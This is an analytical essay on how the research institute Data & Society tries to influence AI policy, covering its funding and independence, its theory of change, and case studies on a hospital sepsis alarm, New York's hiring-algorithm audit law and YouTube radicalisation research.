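# How Data &amp; Society uses social research to influence debate and policy on AI

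## What the institute is and how it expects research to bring change

Data & Society is an independent nonprofit in the United States that calls itself a "research and policy institute" on its *About Us* page. Its researchers study the social effects of data-driven technology, automation and AI, often by interviewing and observing the people who live and work with them. Its policy and communications staff try to bring the findings to journalists, officials and the public. Any effect the institute has must come through what other people do with its research, since it neither sells AI systems nor regulates them.

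The social scientist danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case, founded Data & Society in New York in 2013 while she worked at Microsoft Research. Boing Boing's *NYC think-tank devoted to critical analysis of Big Data seeks fellows* (2013) described a "think/do-tank" and carried its first call for fellows, who were to include activists, journalists and entrepreneurs as well as researchers. The institute launched publicly in 2014 and worked close to government from the start. That January, President Obama had ordered a review of "big data", then the usual name for very large datasets and the methods of mining them. On 17 March the institute co-hosted one of three White House events on the subject, according to NYU Law's *"Big Data" discussion features experts from NYU and the White House* (2014).

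Janet Haven arrived in 2016 as director of programmes. She had spent over a decade at the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropy, where she oversaw funding on technology and civil society. Data & Society announced her appointment as executive director in September 2017, and she still leads the institute. boyd remained president of the board until August 2022 and left the board in March 2023, according to the tax filings on ProPublica's *Data & Society Research Institute* page. She is now an adviser, according to her contributor page at Tech Policy Press.

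### Money and independence

Data & Society's *Annual Report* (2026) lists 46 staff and researchers. The latest audited accounts, Data & Society's *Financial Statements* (2026), show revenue of $6.61 million and spending of $6.67 million for the year to 31 May 2025, with net assets of $10.0 million at year end. Pay and benefits made up 82% of the spending, and rent about 1%. In the year to May 2014, the institute spent only $211,000.

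Most of the money comes from private foundations. The annual report lists 23 supporters, including the Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Hewlett and Open Society foundations. Government grants made up about 1% of revenue. Foundation money arrives unevenly. Revenue fell from $6.2 million in the year to May 2021 to $3.3 million in the next, then recovered to $5.9 million, while spending rose in both years. MacArthur has made 14 grants since 2014, totaling $4.76 million, according to the figures on its *Data & Society Research Institute* page. The most recent, $1.4 million over three years, is for general operating support, which the institute can spend across its work.

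The institute relies heavily on three donors, who supplied about 64% of its revenue in the latest year, up from 46% the year before. The figure may overstate this reliance, since accountants book a firm multi-year pledge as revenue when the donor makes it.

One suspicion about this money is that a technology company paid for its own critic. Data & Society acknowledges in its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023) that it began with a "generous gift from Microsoft", that Microsoft's final grant came in 2017, and that boyd kept her post at Microsoft Research. The institute's published list of funders includes only Microsoft Corporation and Microsoft Research for 2013. By January 2015, when Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* appeared, MacArthur had given $1.2 million, and Gates, Omidyar and Ford had also joined as funders.

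The other suspicion is political. InfluenceWatch, a partisan conservative website that profiles advocacy groups and their donors, mentions the Microsoft gift in its profile, *Data & Society*, but focuses more on the foundations. It counts 12 "left-leaning" ones among the institute's supporters for 2021 and accuses the institute of promoting censorship of online speech.

Since January 2020, a written policy has governed which gifts the institute accepts. Staff look into a donor's ethics, the other groups it supports, its commitment to diversity and the conditions it attaches to the gift. They turn down donors whose conduct clearly conflicts with the institute's values, or whose money might create an appearance of influence. Donors may stay anonymous to the public but must identify themselves to the institute. The institute names funders who have given more than $10,000 and publishes its tax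 filings and audited accounts. It also reserves the right to choose its projects and methods and to decide what to publish.

This addresses concerns about Microsoft's funding better than concerns about the foundations' funding. Microsoft's grants stopped nine years ago, but the gift policy came three years after the last one, so it did not protect the early work. The policy is a weak answer to the charge of political slant and may make the problem worse, because requiring donors to "support and reflect" the institute's values selects for donors who already agree with it. The disclosure is also incomplete. The list of funders gives names and years but no amounts, it still has an "Anonymous" entry under 2022, and the accounts do not name the three largest donors.

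InfluenceWatch cites no case in which a funder changed a finding. Funders seem more likely to influence the choice of subject. At the end of May 2025 the institute held $6.4 million in donor-restricted funds. About $2.5 million of that was for later years' operations and $1.9 million was for "research capacity", but most of the rest was for particular programmes, including labour, health and climate. Grants for particular programmes help determine what researchers study.

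### The theory of change

A theory of change is an organisation's account of the steps by which it expects its activities to produce the results it wants. Writing one down breaks a broad expectation into smaller claims, any of which may turn out false. For instance, a charity that gives away mosquito nets assumes that families will hang them up and sleep under them, and the nets will do little good if they don't.

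According to the World Economic Forum's *Data & Society* page, the institute's early mission was to identify issues where technology and society meet, provide research "that can ground public debates", and build a network of researchers and practitioners to offer "insight and direction". The stated result was a better-informed debate, after which people would decide for themselves. The MacArthur Foundation described the institute similarly when it wrote about its 2016 grant, saying that the institute did not take a particular position on the issues it researched and worked to ensure that informed debates took place.

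By 2023 Data & Society described more steps between research and change. The "Theory of Change" page in its *Annual Report 2023* calls empirical research "a first, crucial step" towards an evidence base for "just data governance", meaning fair rules for how organisations collect and use data. The research has to draw on a range of disciplines and on "lived expertise", the knowledge people gain from being affected by a technology. People must also be able to translate it across communities, and it must be "legible, discoverable, and compelling" to the institute's audiences. By that standard, a sound study fails if nobody outside its discipline can find or follow it. The institute also now named the outcome it wanted, governance that "more equitably serves the public", whereas its early mission had named only a debate. The page does not explain the last step, how a body of evidence leads to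 an actual rule.

The same report gives four pillars, which the institute uses to trace the impact of its work and to judge its successes:

- Change the terms of debate, by challenging "technosolutionist narratives" and pressing for a more specific understanding of what technology does in a given setting.
- Shift power, by putting affected communities in the foreground and offering approaches to design and governance that start from equity and justice.
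- Shape policy and practice, by informing new rules on data with evidence from empirical research.
- Build organisational trust and equity among the institute's own staff and network.

Technosolutionism is the belief that technology is the best or only answer to a social problem, for example that a chatbot is the remedy for a shortage of therapists. Critics of technosolutionism may still think the chatbot is useful, but they object to treating it as the answer without asking why therapists are scarce and what else might help.

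The trust-and-equity pillar concerns how the institute runs itself, so it is more a condition for the work than an effect the work has on the world. The aim of shifting power is harder to reconcile with the earlier stance. An organisation can supply evidence to all sides of a debate without saying who should win, but it has to take a side if it aims to move power from one group to another. The 2025 strategy names the technology industry as the group that should lose some power.

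Taken together, these texts imply a strategy that rests on four premises. The division and the wording are the author's reconstruction, not the institute's own:

1. Public debate about data and AI lacks evidence from the people whom the technology affects.
2. Social research in the field can supply that evidence.
3. A research community and careful translation, which means turning findings into briefs, articles, events and training that outsiders can use, can carry the evidence to the people who shape debate.
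4. When those people understand the technology differently, rules and practice change.

Haven has herself stated the premises about missing evidence and field research. On her appointment in 2017, she spoke of grounding "the cycles of hype" about technology in empirical evidence. In her letter opening the 2026 annual report, she wrote that too much of what passes for AI's effect on society comes from hype and industry publicity, and that rigorous social science is "the corrective". The fellowship programme, which began with the institute, puts the premise about a research community into practice. The clearest statement of the step from understanding to decisions is in the notes to the accounts, where one of the four programme objectives is that civil society, media, policymakers and industry should engage with the research, so as to "inform and reframe decision-making around technology".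 MacArthur listed nearly identical objectives when it described its 2018 grant, so this part of the strategy has stayed fairly steady, even as the institute became more open about whose side it is on.

### Two ways of using research

How plausible the strategy is depends a good deal on what it means to "use" research. The American policy scholar Carol Weiss distinguished instrumental from conceptual use, and most later writers start from that distinction. In instrumental use, an official reads a study and makes a particular decision because of it. In conceptual use, research changes how people think about an issue, often without leading to any single decision. Suppose researchers find that scheduling software sends shop workers home early without pay. If a city council then requires two weeks' notice of shifts because of the study, it has used the study instrumentally. If journalists and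 councillors only start to think of scheduling software as a labour issue rather than a matter of efficiency, they have used the study conceptually.

Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career between research and policy, concludes from Weiss's 1977 article that conceptual use of research is probably far more common than the instrumental use people assume is normal. Davies and Nutley (2015) similarly argue in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research* that scholars in the field have paid too much attention to a tidy sequence in which a decision-maker has a question, looks for evidence, weighs it and applies it.

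*The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) describes seven ways in which research enters policy. According to the article's summary on AcaWiki, a wiki of digests of academic papers, a commissioned study can directly influence a decision only when several conditions coincide. There must be a well-defined decision and people with the authority to make it. The issue must depend at least partly on information, and somebody must have worked out which information. The research must fit the circumstances of the decision, and its findings must be clear and strong. The decision-makers must receive the findings while they are still deciding, and must understand them. The findings must also not run counter to strong political interests. Weiss thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect this often, and observed that the studies that do have a direct effect usually bear on fairly minor decisions.

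She thought research has most of its influence through what she called enlightenment, in which concepts and general findings slowly spread through the informed public until they shape how people see a problem. This worried her somewhat, because wrong ideas spread the same way as right ones and sensational results crowd out important ones. Social research also tends to complicate a question, so advocates of almost any policy can find some study to support them. She also noted that the intellectual fashions of a period affect what funders pay for, and therefore what researchers can study. Earmarked grants influence the institute in much the same way.

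On this account, the institute's premises rely mostly on conceptual use. The claim that debate lacks evidence from affected people concerns how the public and officials picture the technology. Field research can serve either use, but a study of how nurses or drivers cope with a new system more readily changes what people think the problem is than helps an official choose between options. Field research serves an instrumental purpose when it produces something an agency can adopt, such as a procedure for assessing a system's effects. The network and the translation work also serve both uses, since a magazine article or public event is meant to build general understanding, while a comment on a draft regulation is meant to influence one decision.

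The strategy's riskiest premise is that changed understanding leads to changed rules, because conceptual use must at some point turn into instrumental use, to which all of Weiss's conditions apply. Her condition about political interests is the hardest for this institute to meet, since research that questions the case for rapid adoption of AI will often conflict with the interests of large companies and of the officials who have sided with them. Weiss did think that once a debate has hardened, research stands a better chance if it finds partisans ready to fight for it. That is a reason for the institute to work with allies, although doing so also gives critics such as InfluenceWatch more to cite.

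Haven claims both kinds of influence in her letter opening the 2023 report. She writes that the institute's evidence has helped to "meaningfully change the terms of the debate" about automated technologies, and she points to a draft White House memo on federal agencies' use of AI that features two methods the institute had long advocated. The memo claim is easier to check, since an outsider can compare the memo's text with the institute's earlier publications and look for others who were recommending the same methods. There is no such document for the terms of a whole debate, and the institute was one of many participants.

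## Sociotechnical research as evidence about AI

The rigorous social science that Haven calls the corrective to hype is sociotechnical research, which studies a technology in its social, political and cultural context. She explained in an interview with ACM (2023), the professional society for computing, that sociotechnical researchers never assume they can predict a technology's impact "from its technical properties alone". They look for the workflows and infrastructure, often invisible, that a new tool has to fit into. They also ask whether the tool suits the problem at all, and how it might work alongside non-technical remedies.

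*A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (Chen and Metcalf, 2024) traces the sociotechnical approach to the Tavistock Institute, which a group of British sociologists founded after working for the military in the Second World War. One of their first clients owned a large coal mine and had brought in machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns were cancelling the gain. The sociologists watched the miners and interviewed them. Under the old system, the men had worked in small, stable teams, each in charge of its own tunnel and paid by the weight of coal it dug, so a team could see how well it was doing and compete with the others. The new machines needed many men at once, and the new measure of productivity combined their output. The machinery worked, but the Tavistock group concluded that the mine would recover its efficiency only if the owner treated the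 machines and the miners' social life as a single system.

Chen and Metcalf present this kind of analysis as a complement to technical testing, which is still the way to find out whether code works or a system runs reliably in the laboratory. Their colleagues Oduro and Kneese (2024) give an example of what technical testing can miss in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*. Two autonomous vehicles crashed during public testing, although both had appropriate safety features. Federal investigators blamed the crashes on human operators who rarely used the features or hesitated to use them.

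### What other methods can and can't tell

Suppose a hospital buys software that warns of a dangerous infection. A technical benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known answers, would show how many past infections the software catches and how many false alarms it raises. A randomised trial could show whether fewer patients die when doctors have the software, and a survey could estimate the share of nurses nationwide who ignore such warnings. The hospital might still not know what happens between the warning and the treatment, including who sees the warning, whom they tell, and what they do if the doctor disagrees. To find out, somebody has to watch or ask the people involved, because readers have no way to check a commentator's guess, even if it is right.

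Sociotechnical researchers also use quantitative methods. Oduro and Kneese include in the tradition the large housing audits in which researchers and community groups, with federal support, exposed discrimination against Black buyers and tenants. They also include newer audits that use data donated by users to examine AI systems. In these audits, as in ethnography, which is based on long observation of people in their own setting, researchers study a system in use.

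The two briefs argue from other people's fieldwork and sometimes claim more than it can support. Oduro and Kneese write that outcomes "significantly increase" for communities, users and developers when AI projects adopt sociotechnical approaches. They cite a handbook chapter on a conceptual model, a book on racism in search engines and a book on the surveillance of truck drivers. These sources are thin support for a claim about how much outcomes improve, which would require comparing projects that used the approach with similar ones that did not.

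### Nurses and the sepsis alarm

The institute's best-known example of the method is a study of Sepsis Watch, a tool that Duke University and its health system built for Duke's emergency department. Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but find hard to diagnose, so early warning matters. The tool estimates how likely a patient is to develop sepsis using deep learning, a technique that finds patterns in large amounts of data. Duke assembled the development team in 2016. In a 2020 paper on the project, Mark Sendak and his Duke colleagues called successful uses of machine learning in routine care "exceedingly rare" and said that the literature described the barriers poorly, so the developers themselves saw a gap for this kind of research to fill.

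Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist at Data & Society, studied what it takes to make such a tool work in a hospital. Elish (2018) drew on about 20 hours of interviews with technologists, clinicians and administrators, and about 15 hours of observation in the emergency department and the cardiac intensive care unit. She then wrote the main report with Elizabeth Anne Watkins. PS News (2023), an Australian news site for public servants, describes the whole study as two years long.

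In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) found that the tool disrupted the hospital's social structures, which people had to repair before it could work as intended. The tool changed workflows and broke unspoken rules about who tells whom what. Most of the repair fell to the rapid response nurses, who had to bring a patient's risk score to a doctor above them in the hierarchy in a way the doctor would accept. This took tact and knowledge of the team's schedules, according to the institute's page for a talk on the study, *Disruption and Repair*. The designers had modelled the physicians' diagnostic skill but had not considered that nurses and technicians would do most of the work of handling the program and interpreting its output.

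Testing the model on past patient records would have missed all this, because those records don't show nurses deciding how to approach doctors. The finding also implies that hospitals need to train nurses as well as physicians on such a tool.

Chen and Metcalf write that the system was effective partly because staff adapted to it. That is plausible, but measuring how much the nurses' work mattered to patients would require comparing units where nurses did this work with units where they did not. Elish was also close to the people she studied. She and several members of the Duke team co-wrote a paper on the same project, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). Researchers often need such closeness to get access, and it could make them too kind to a project, but it also gives insiders a chance to object if the account is wrong. Dina Sarro, a Duke nurse practitioner,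 and William Ratliff, a programme manager, joined Elish in the talk to discuss the nurses' role, so at least some of the staff seem to have recognised their work in her account.

Home health aides had less room to adapt than the staff at Duke when federal lawmakers made "electronic visit verification" compulsory for care funded by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Under the 2016 law, aides must log their activities in an app that tracks their location. Lawmakers wanted to reduce fraud and waste, and vendors promised efficiency. The institute's Alexandra Mateescu studied the results in a 2021 report, which Chen and Metcalf summarise. Much of an aide's work does not divide into tasks that an app can record, and aides felt burdened, watched and in some cases treated as criminals. The app could make care worse even if tests showed that it logged locations correctly.

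### New York's law on hiring algorithms

*Null Compliance* is about a law rather than a single tool, and its evidence is mostly a count. New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, becoming the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers automated employment decision tools, software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Employers must also tell candidates that they use the tool.

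The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7. American regulators have long used the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum, in the hope that applicants will avoid biased employers and that employers will then buy fairer tools.

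For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers at Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports tested what a job seeker could find by training 155 Cornell students to search as applicants would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list of 511, mostly firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates, plus leading internship providers. The researchers then checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed and found two more audits.

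| Employers checked | Number | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer decides whether it does, so the table does not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two firms could lease identical software and only one would need an audit, because they gave different accounts of how they make decisions.

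An employer with nothing on its website may therefore be acting lawfully. It may not use such a tool, or its tool may fall outside the definition. It may email its notices to applicants, or have put its audit on a page that the students never reached. But it may also be breaking the law, because it doesn't know the law exists, is still looking for an auditor while it uses the tool, or has an audit and would rather not show it. People outside the firm can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, because they don't know whether the law applies to the firm. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

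The published audits look suspiciously good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, workers in the auditing industry told Lara Groves and colleagues that many and perhaps most tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The tools in the published audits may be fair, but employers also have a financial reason to withhold low ratios. A violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help a plaintiff or a federal agency win a much larger case. The researchers found one employer that had taken down an audit with low ratios before their study began, though they could not establish why.

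Sociotechnical research can add to a bias audit, which is itself a technical test. An auditor can calculate every ratio correctly without learning how many other employers withheld theirs or whether applicants could find the results. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Employers had also left out 20% of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous people, because the city's rules allow them to omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Even a complete audit would not show how biased the human alternative was.

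The paper acknowledges several limits. Employers who hire Cornell graduates mostly offer professional jobs, and AI may be more or less common in hiring for other work. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only after someone applies. The fieldwork also took place within about four months of the start of enforcement. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a public summary, says more bluntly that the law "was falling far short of its goals". The students' experience supports that well for the goal of informing job seekers, but the paper says the law's design stops anyone from knowing whether it reduces discrimination. The paper also describes some promise in the law, because an audit forces employers to think about what their tools do, and one firm said it had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

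Later work has mostly supported these findings. Marissa Gerchick and colleagues (2025) gathered the 116 audits they knew to be public up to early November 2024, and described extensive difficulties in finding them and extracting the data. Publishing every audit still wouldn't rule out discrimination, because a Stanford study found that tools can pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race and role, as Dunham reported in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026).

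The most important official finding came from the New York State Comptroller, whose auditors examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In December 2025 they called it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Enforcement also depends on complaints. *Null Compliance* had reported no known complaints and argued that applicants could rarely know they had grounds for one. Many who did try to complain through the city's 311 hotline would not have reached the department, since 75% of the auditors' test calls never did.

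The 17 problems are potential breaches, not proven ones, and they concern audits that companies published, so these official findings do not supply the missing denominator. Enforcement may improve, since the DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and lists algorithmic decisions among its priorities, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from another law firm, WilmerHale. The commissioner's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, The Chief reported in October 2026 in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The City Council has also ordered a study of how hiring and management algorithms affect employees, in *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026). But more staff will not remove the employer's discretion. The researchers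 proposed covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says about how it uses the result.

### Objections

Fieldwork usually covers a few people, whom researchers choose for their knowledge of the subject rather than at random. Such a sample, which statisticians call purposive, cannot show how common anything is. The nurses at Duke's hospital in North Carolina, for example, may be unusual. The usual reply is that the researchers were asking how something happens, and one well-documented case can be enough to show that. Duke is a counterexample to the claim that a sepsis tool works by itself once the model is accurate. A case study can also help researchers decide what to ask in a later survey, since they would not think to ask nurses nationwide about handling risk scores without knowing that nurses handle them.

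The reply is good as long as the claims are modest, but they aren't always. Chen and Metcalf write that digital technologies offered as solutions to social problems "often fail to meet their promised purpose", but the handful of cases they use to illustrate their argument can't show how often such projects fail. *Null Compliance* has stronger evidence because it drew its employers at random, though from a narrow list.

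Another worry is that the institute knows what it wants to find before it does the research. Data & Society says on its research page that the realities of people who "may be adversely affected" by a technology inform its questions. In 2024 it said on its home page that its work "shows why" data-driven systems "must be grounded in equity and human dignity", a conclusion that no interview could overturn. Chen and Metcalf answer that "sociotechnical" refers to an empirical method and is not a synonym for "ethical", "good" or "woke". Yet one of the three questions they want policymakers to ask, "What power inequalities are at play?", presupposes that there are some.

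All researchers choose their questions for some reason, and they can still get answers they don't want. The greater risk is in whom they ask. A team that looks mainly for people a system may have harmed will hear mainly about harm, and could miss users who are glad of the system. The studies are more restrained than the mission statements. Elish and Watkins described a tool that a hospital got to work, and credited the nurses. *Null Compliance*, which had funding from the Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations, did not accuse any of the 373 employers without a published audit of breaking the law. Its team invited corrections and published their archive. State auditors, who were not involved in the research, were at least as critical of the law's enforcement. An ethnography is harder to check in this way, because nobody can go back and watch the same ward in the same months.

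Speed is another problem, because a company may replace its AI model several times during a two-year study. Oduro and Kneese also concede that older methods for finding harm depend on knowing how a system will be used and by whom, while a single generative model, which writes text or makes images, may serve thousands of purposes. They point to quicker and more flexible methods, such as the one used in a University of Washington study, in which researchers recorded their own use of generative AI over several months and found subtle prejudice against disabled people in some of the results. Counting can be faster still. The students in New York collected their data in 17 days, although the paper came out the following June.

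Institutions change more slowly than software. A more accurate sepsis model would still produce a score that somebody has to take to a doctor, so the Duke findings should outlast the version Elish observed. They would no longer apply if a redesign sent the warning straight to the doctor or ordered the treatment itself. Researchers therefore need to state which parts of the surrounding system their findings depend on, so that readers can tell when those parts have changed.

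Mental health is a hard test of social research as evidence about AI. In 2024 Data & Society published a report by Livia Garofalo on how teletherapy platforms were changing the work of therapists. In 2025 and 2026 its researchers moved on to interviews about chatbots that people use for mental health support. A benchmark can score a chatbot's replies to someone in crisis, but interviews can show why that person turned to a chatbot and whom they stopped talking to. If people say they use one because they can't afford a therapist, that finding will still hold after the next model is released, but it may not if their reason is that the chatbot always agrees with them. Interviews with users can't show whether chatbots leave people better or worse off on average, because that requires a comparison with similar people who didn't use one.

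## Building a research community and changing the public debate

A study of nurses or job seekers can influence public debate only if people outside the research team use it. To encourage this, Data & Society relies on translation and field building. Field building means creating a lasting community of researchers and practitioners through fellowships, workshops, shared concepts and networks.

### Fellows, affiliates and shared words

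Since 2014 the institute has hosted data scientists, lawyers, librarians, ethnographers, historians and activists as fellows, according to Data & Society's annual report for 2023. This mix is useful because an ethnographer can learn which facts a lawyer could use, and both keep the contact when the fellowship ends. The two fellows who finished in 2023 were less varied than the activists, journalists and entrepreneurs of the first call for fellows. Lindsey Cameron, of the Wharton School, studied race and gender in gig work, and Christina Harrington, a designer and researcher, studied how older African Americans use voice technology. The annual report for 2025 has no section on fellowships.

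The affiliates programme now seems to account for more of the network. It added 22 members in 2023, who work with staff on funded projects or take part in events. The institute says a shared vision of technology's future brings them together. That makes cooperation easier, but people who join because they agree are less likely to catch one another's mistakes.

Data & Society uses workshops to involve a wider group of people. A two-day workshop in 2023 examined the "digital others" that companies and governments build from people's data, including deepfakes and predictions of a person's appearance from DNA. Within two days of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the institute had used its network to bring together officials who worked on the order and more than 50 researchers who wanted to help carry it out.

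Shared concepts also help hold a field together. Data & Society's *Keywords of the Datafied State* (2024) is a collection of 15 essays on words that matter when governments run on data, such as "bureaucracy", "digital IDs" and "missing data". The editors, Jenna Burrell, Ranjit Singh and Patrick Davison, began with a workshop on the drafts. They asked different teams to define the same word because they doubted that it should have one conclusive definition. They also encouraged academics to write with people new to scholarly publishing. Three professors at Bucknell University and Terrell Mosley, who helps people returning from prison in Pennsylvania, wrote together about "counterdata", records that people gather to challenge official ones.

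A vocabulary of this kind helps a field agree on questions more than on answers. That suits scholars but is less useful to an official who needs a definition for a contract. The vocabulary does leave room for dissent. Youngrim Kim's essay describes South Koreans who helped their government and technology companies build a COVID-19 surveillance system out of patriotism and duty. She calls it a Western conceit to assume that citizens mainly resist the state.

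### From findings to headlines

The institute's work on red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its flaws, is a successful example of translating research for policymakers and the public. In August 2023, its researchers observed a public red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. They used their observations in a policy brief and an article for Tech Policy Press, arguing that red-teaming is useful but should be combined with other checks, such as outside audits. The institute's press highlights include an Axios story from that October on what Biden's reliance on red-teaming left out.

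Researchers also write short pieces for Points, the institute's blog. Robyn Caplan wrote there about how young TikTok users reacted to congressional hearings on the app, including their disappointment at how little the politicians knew about it. The communications staff run teaching sessions and meetings for journalists, editors and publishers, so that reporters know the subject before a story breaks. The institute has also produced an animated preview of the report on teletherapy (Data & Society, 2024) and held a bilingual event on a study of essential workers' health data.

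The largest recent effort was "Understanding AI", a four-part series of talks in 2025 with the New York Public Library on AI's effects on democracy, the environment and work. The talks sold out, and Data & Society counts thousands of participants. Its report for 2023 lists 13 press highlights and over 650 registrations for an online panel on the executive order.

These figures measure what the institute produced and how many people were interested, but not whether anybody understood AI better afterwards. The institute gives no comparison of what its audiences believed before and after. The organisers of the library series could make one fairly easily by putting the same questions to ticket-holders, and to people who wanted a ticket but missed out, before the first talk and some months after the last.

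The questions would need to distinguish better understanding from persuasion, because the series had a message. Haven wrote that it countered the technology industry's "narrative monopoly". The institute now lists "counternarratives" among its main tools, meaning accounts that challenge the industry's own, especially its claim that the spread of technology is inevitable. Agreement with the institute would show that people had been persuaded, so the questions would also need to test whether they had become better at judging claims about AI, including the institute's.

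### Alternative Influence

Rebecca Lewis's *Alternative Influence* (2018), one of the institute's best-known reports, mapped about 65 political commentators across 81 YouTube channels. They ranged from mainstream libertarians and conservatives to open white nationalists. Lewis argued that they shared an opposition to feminism, social justice and left-wing politics, and she named them the Alternative Influence Network.

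YouTube provides no data on guest appearances, so Lewis recorded those from January 2017 to April 2018 by hand, using video titles and sometimes the videos themselves. She used a snowball sample, checking each guest's own channel to see whom that person hosted. On her diagram, a line joins any two people who appeared in a video together. The psychologist Jordan Peterson and the white nationalist Richard Spencer never did, but both appeared with Carl Benjamin, a British YouTuber who had a friendly talk with Peterson in 2017 and debated Spencer in 2018. Lewis also watched hundreds of hours of video and analysed the transcripts of two channels in depth.

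Part of the result follows from the sampling method, which added commentators who had appeared with somebody already in the sample, so the network was bound to look connected. A line between two commentators can represent a hostile debate or a friendly chat, and it does not show that any viewer went from one channel to the other.

Lewis argued that guest appearances let viewers meet, and come to trust, increasingly extreme people. Her main example was the talk-show host Dave Rubin, who let Stefan Molyneux, a promoter of scientific racism, speak largely unchallenged and then linked to his material. She also argued that audiences could push hosts towards extremism by rewarding more extreme videos. She called radicalisation on YouTube a social problem as well as a technical one, and wrote that this pathway would remain even if YouTube removed its recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses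 which videos to suggest next.

Her evidence about viewers was thin, consisting mostly of comments under videos, such as one from a person who had never heard of Molyneux and now planned to subscribe. She acknowledged that more research was needed to show how far such appearances radicalise anyone, but in her summary she stated flatly that the network "facilitates radicalization".

The press covered the report immediately. The Daily Beast interviewed Lewis for *Inside YouTube's Far-Right Radicalization Factory* and described the guest appearances fairly accurately, but its opening lines said the network was "pulling YouTubers down the rabbit hole of extremism". The next day, the Columbia Journalism Review went further in *YouTube's secret life as an engine for right-wing radicalization* (2018), presenting the network as "a deliberate attempt to radicalize users", whereas Lewis had described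 a loose set of people who gained from one another's audiences. The article added that YouTube's recommendations made the problem worse.

In the years that followed, public debate paid more attention to YouTube's algorithm than to the guests on its channels. Lewis (2020), in *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine*, complained of a "constant drumbeat" in the media about recommendations. Reason (2022), a libertarian magazine whose YouTube channel Lewis had mentioned, mocked the Daily Beast for calling YouTube's algorithm a radicalisation factory. The Daily Beast's headline had named only YouTube. Some journalists did distinguish between the algorithm and YouTube as a whole. The Markup reported that Lewis saw the algorithm as only part of the problem, and a later article in CJR explained the network she had studied by its guests and debates.

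### What later studies found

Other researchers used Lewis's map as a starting point, which is better evidence of field building than a count of affiliates. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) took some of their first channels from her report and analysed 72 million comments on 349 channels. They found that people who at first commented only on milder channels consistently went on to comment on white supremacist alt-right channels, where they made up a significant share of commenters. In their simulations, suggested channels led to alt-right content, but suggested videos did not.

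This is the closest support for Lewis's pathway. But some people comment to object, and the researchers could not tell why anyone moved. Their simulations also left out personalisation, the way YouTube adapts its suggestions to what a person has watched.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020, including the videos YouTube suggested to them. Their list of "alternative" channels included the channels Lewis had identified. Among people who did not already subscribe to alternative or extremist channels, only 3% watched a video from one after a recommendation. Most of the viewing came from a small group with high levels of racial and gender resentment, who often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites.

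*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used bots to separate the algorithm's effect from viewers' own taste. The bots copied the viewing histories of 125 real people, many of them heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that history. One then watched what the person had watched next, while the other three followed YouTube's suggestions. On average, the suggestions led to less partisan videos than the person's own choices did, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers.

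That result is evidence against the rabbit hole theory, but it has little bearing on Lewis's argument. In the study's design, any viewing the algorithm did not cause counts as the viewer's preference. That would include a Rubin fan looking up Molyneux after seeing him as a guest on Rubin's show.

The evidence on YouTube's recommendations is mixed. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) argues that earlier audits underestimated the algorithm's effect because they used fake accounts with no viewing history. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes one audit, with 100,000 fake accounts, that found more suggestions from extremist or conspiratorial channels, particularly for accounts with far-right tastes. Another, with 360 bots, found that YouTube steered users towards the centre. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019, so studies of later years cannot show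 that the version running when Lewis wrote was harmless. Chen and colleagues note that the people most open to radicalisation may already have been radicalised by then.

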